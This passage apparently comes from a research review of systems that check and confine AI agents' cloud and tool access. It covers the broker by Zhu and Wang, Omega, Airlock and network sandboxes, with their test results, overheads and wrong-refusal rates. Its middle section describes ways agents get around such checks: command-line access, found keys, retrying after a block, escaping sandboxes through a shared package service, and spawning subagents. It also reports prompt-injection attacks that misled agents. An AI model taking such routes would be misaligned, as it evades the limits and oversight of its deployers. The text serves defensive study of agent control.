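The 18 cases show that the broker can enforce its rules in the intended order, but not how often it would stop a real agent, because the researchers scripted every request and chose the faults themselves. No model selected a tool or looked for a way around the broker, and no cloud provider took part. Even if the 16 unsafe cases had been a random sample, a broker that failed 10% of the time would have had about a 19% chance of handling all 16 correctly. The two legitimate cases are even weaker evidence about wrong refusals, since a broker that refused half of all legitimate requests would still accept both one time in four.

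Zhu and Wang also prove that a resource in their design becomes usable only if it fits the deployer's current limits. The proof covers far more situations than the test, but it assumes that the provider's evidence is genuine and that every relevant request goes through the broker.

### Omega's limits on tools and agents

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, an older system that checks calls before an agent makes them. Omega is designed to run many agents inside one protected virtual machine (a simulated computer). A policy lists the tools and other agents that each agent may call. In one example, a coordinating agent may call only a tool that supplies market data and an agent that analyses the data. A policy can also restrict the contents of a call, cap the number of calls or require the user's confirmation. Omega enforces these rules outside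 the agent's program, so the agent can't edit them.

Omega's policies could limit an agent to renting one small machine. But they apply to the request, not the machine the agent receives, so they would not detect an unexpected administrator credential that came with it. Zhu and Wang's broker is meant to detect such credentials.

Bodea and colleagues tested five kinds of attack in which malicious text misled an agent. In one, a user asked for a guitar and the agent tried to buy two. This attack succeeded 90% of the time without a policy and never succeeded with a policy that allowed one purchase. The success rates of the other four attacks fell from at least 99.5% to zero, although in one case this depended on the user refusing to confirm an altered payment.

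The researchers used mock tools and wrote a policy to fit each attack. Their results show that a suitable policy can block a known attack, but a deployer would have to write policies before knowing what an agent might do. The prototype also lacked the hardware barrier meant to protect Omega from its own agents, so the experiments tested Omega's rules but not its isolation.

### Routes around the check

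The main objection to both systems is that they govern only the requests that pass through them. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that their guarantee excludes general use of the command line, direct network access and unregistered tool servers. A coding agent usually has a command line, so it could open a free account with another provider or use a key it found in an old file, and the broker would have no record of either.

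The broker's recall is limited because it can only refuse acquisitions that go through it. If 60% of unsanctioned acquisitions do and it refuses them all, its recall is 60%. Actual recall could be much lower, because an agent that is refused may try another route, as Codex did when security software blocked its download of Python.

A deployer can respond by closing every route out except the one that passes through the check. It then doesn't have to recognise an unapproved server among thousands of ordinary connections. This kind of isolation is easier to define precisely than detection, but it is still hard to achieve.

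One part of the solution is to keep credentials away from the agent. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a design that keeps credentials behind the boundary where software checks each call, so an agent that gets around the boundary has no credential to use. The checking software also has to run outside the agent's program. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit can't guarantee that an agent won't bypass it, because the two share memory.

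Network access also needs its own barrier. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) contrasts a guard, which checks the call an agent proposes, with a sandbox, which responds when the running program tries to access a resource. A sandbox can therefore block a script's network connection even if the command that started the script looked harmless.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a barrier in use. A separate component examines each sandbox's traffic and forwards only what the policy allows. It can send requests for software packages to internal copies, so agents can still install what they need. OpenAI's sandboxes also had no direct internet access, but its agents escaped through flaws in a shared package service. Any service that agents can reach therefore needs the same protection as the rest of the barrier.

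In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) propose stronger isolation. The agent runs in one virtual machine, while a second holds the credentials and checks every file and network request. The hardware separates the two machines from each other and from the host computer. Even an agent that takes full control of its own machine shouldn't be able to change the rules or erase the log. If it reaches the network without passing the check, it still won't have the user's credentials.

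These guarantees assume that the hardware, its built-in software and the second machine have no exploitable flaws. The evaluation measured Airlock's speed but didn't test its resistance to attack. Airlock also doesn't stop an agent from misusing services that the policy permits. An agent could presumably start extra subagents inside its own machine, and Airlock would record only more requests to an approved model. The isolation wouldn't limit those requests, though a quota could.

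### The cost to legitimate work

The measured delays are mostly small:

| System | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Wang's design | Median time for a complete sequence of decisions | About 2 milliseconds |
| Omega | One policy check | 39.8 milliseconds, under 2.5% of a model request |
| Omega | Time per turn, compared with ordinary virtual machines | 7% longer |
| Omega | Time per turn, compared with containers | 36% longer |
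| Airlock | Time per task | 7% longer |
| Airlock with a tamper-proof log | Time per task, compared with Airlock alone | 4% longer |

The figure of 2 milliseconds excludes storage, network delays and the wait for a provider's answer, so a real deployment would be slower. Omega's overheads are larger partly because it also protects the GPU's memory, which is separate from checking permissions. Airlock's figure comes from 12 tasks, each run six times on a development board. Local work took 33% longer, but the agents spent most of their time waiting for a remote model, so users would notice a much smaller delay.

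Wrong refusals could be a bigger problem than the delays. Zhou and Zhang note that if a tool's description lists effects the tool can't have, checks based on it may block permitted work. Leaving out a real effect may let unauthorised behaviour through. Zhu and Wang prefer to refuse when evidence is missing, which is often the case. They searched 32 parts of public specifications and benchmarks for 39 pieces of information that their check uses. No part contained all 39, and about 99% of the possible matches were missing. A deployer would need software to query each provider directly, and a harmless machine from an unsupported provider would stay on hold.

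When misconduct is rare, wrong refusals can outnumber correct ones. A company's agents might acquire 1,000 resources in a month, two of them unsanctioned. If the broker refuses both and 5% of the rest, the company interrupts about 50 legitimate jobs to prevent two unsanctioned acquisitions.

Omega's tests don't establish how often a policy would interrupt ordinary work, because Bodea and colleagues don't report a result with the policy switched on and no attack. A deployer would face that situation most of the time. With the best of three models, agents made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal use and 71.2% under attack. Enforcing Omega's policy during the attack raised the figure to 81%, because the refusals helped the model to correct itself.

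A deployer can send uncertain cases to a person, but frequent requests take up that person's time. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related requests and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. An agent could also look for a plan that fits its existing permissions, such as processing records on its own machine instead of sending them to an outside service. Without such measures, reviewers could stop checking requests carefully, as people do with frequent alarms, because someone who has approved dozens of harmless servers that day is unlikely to look closely at the next one.
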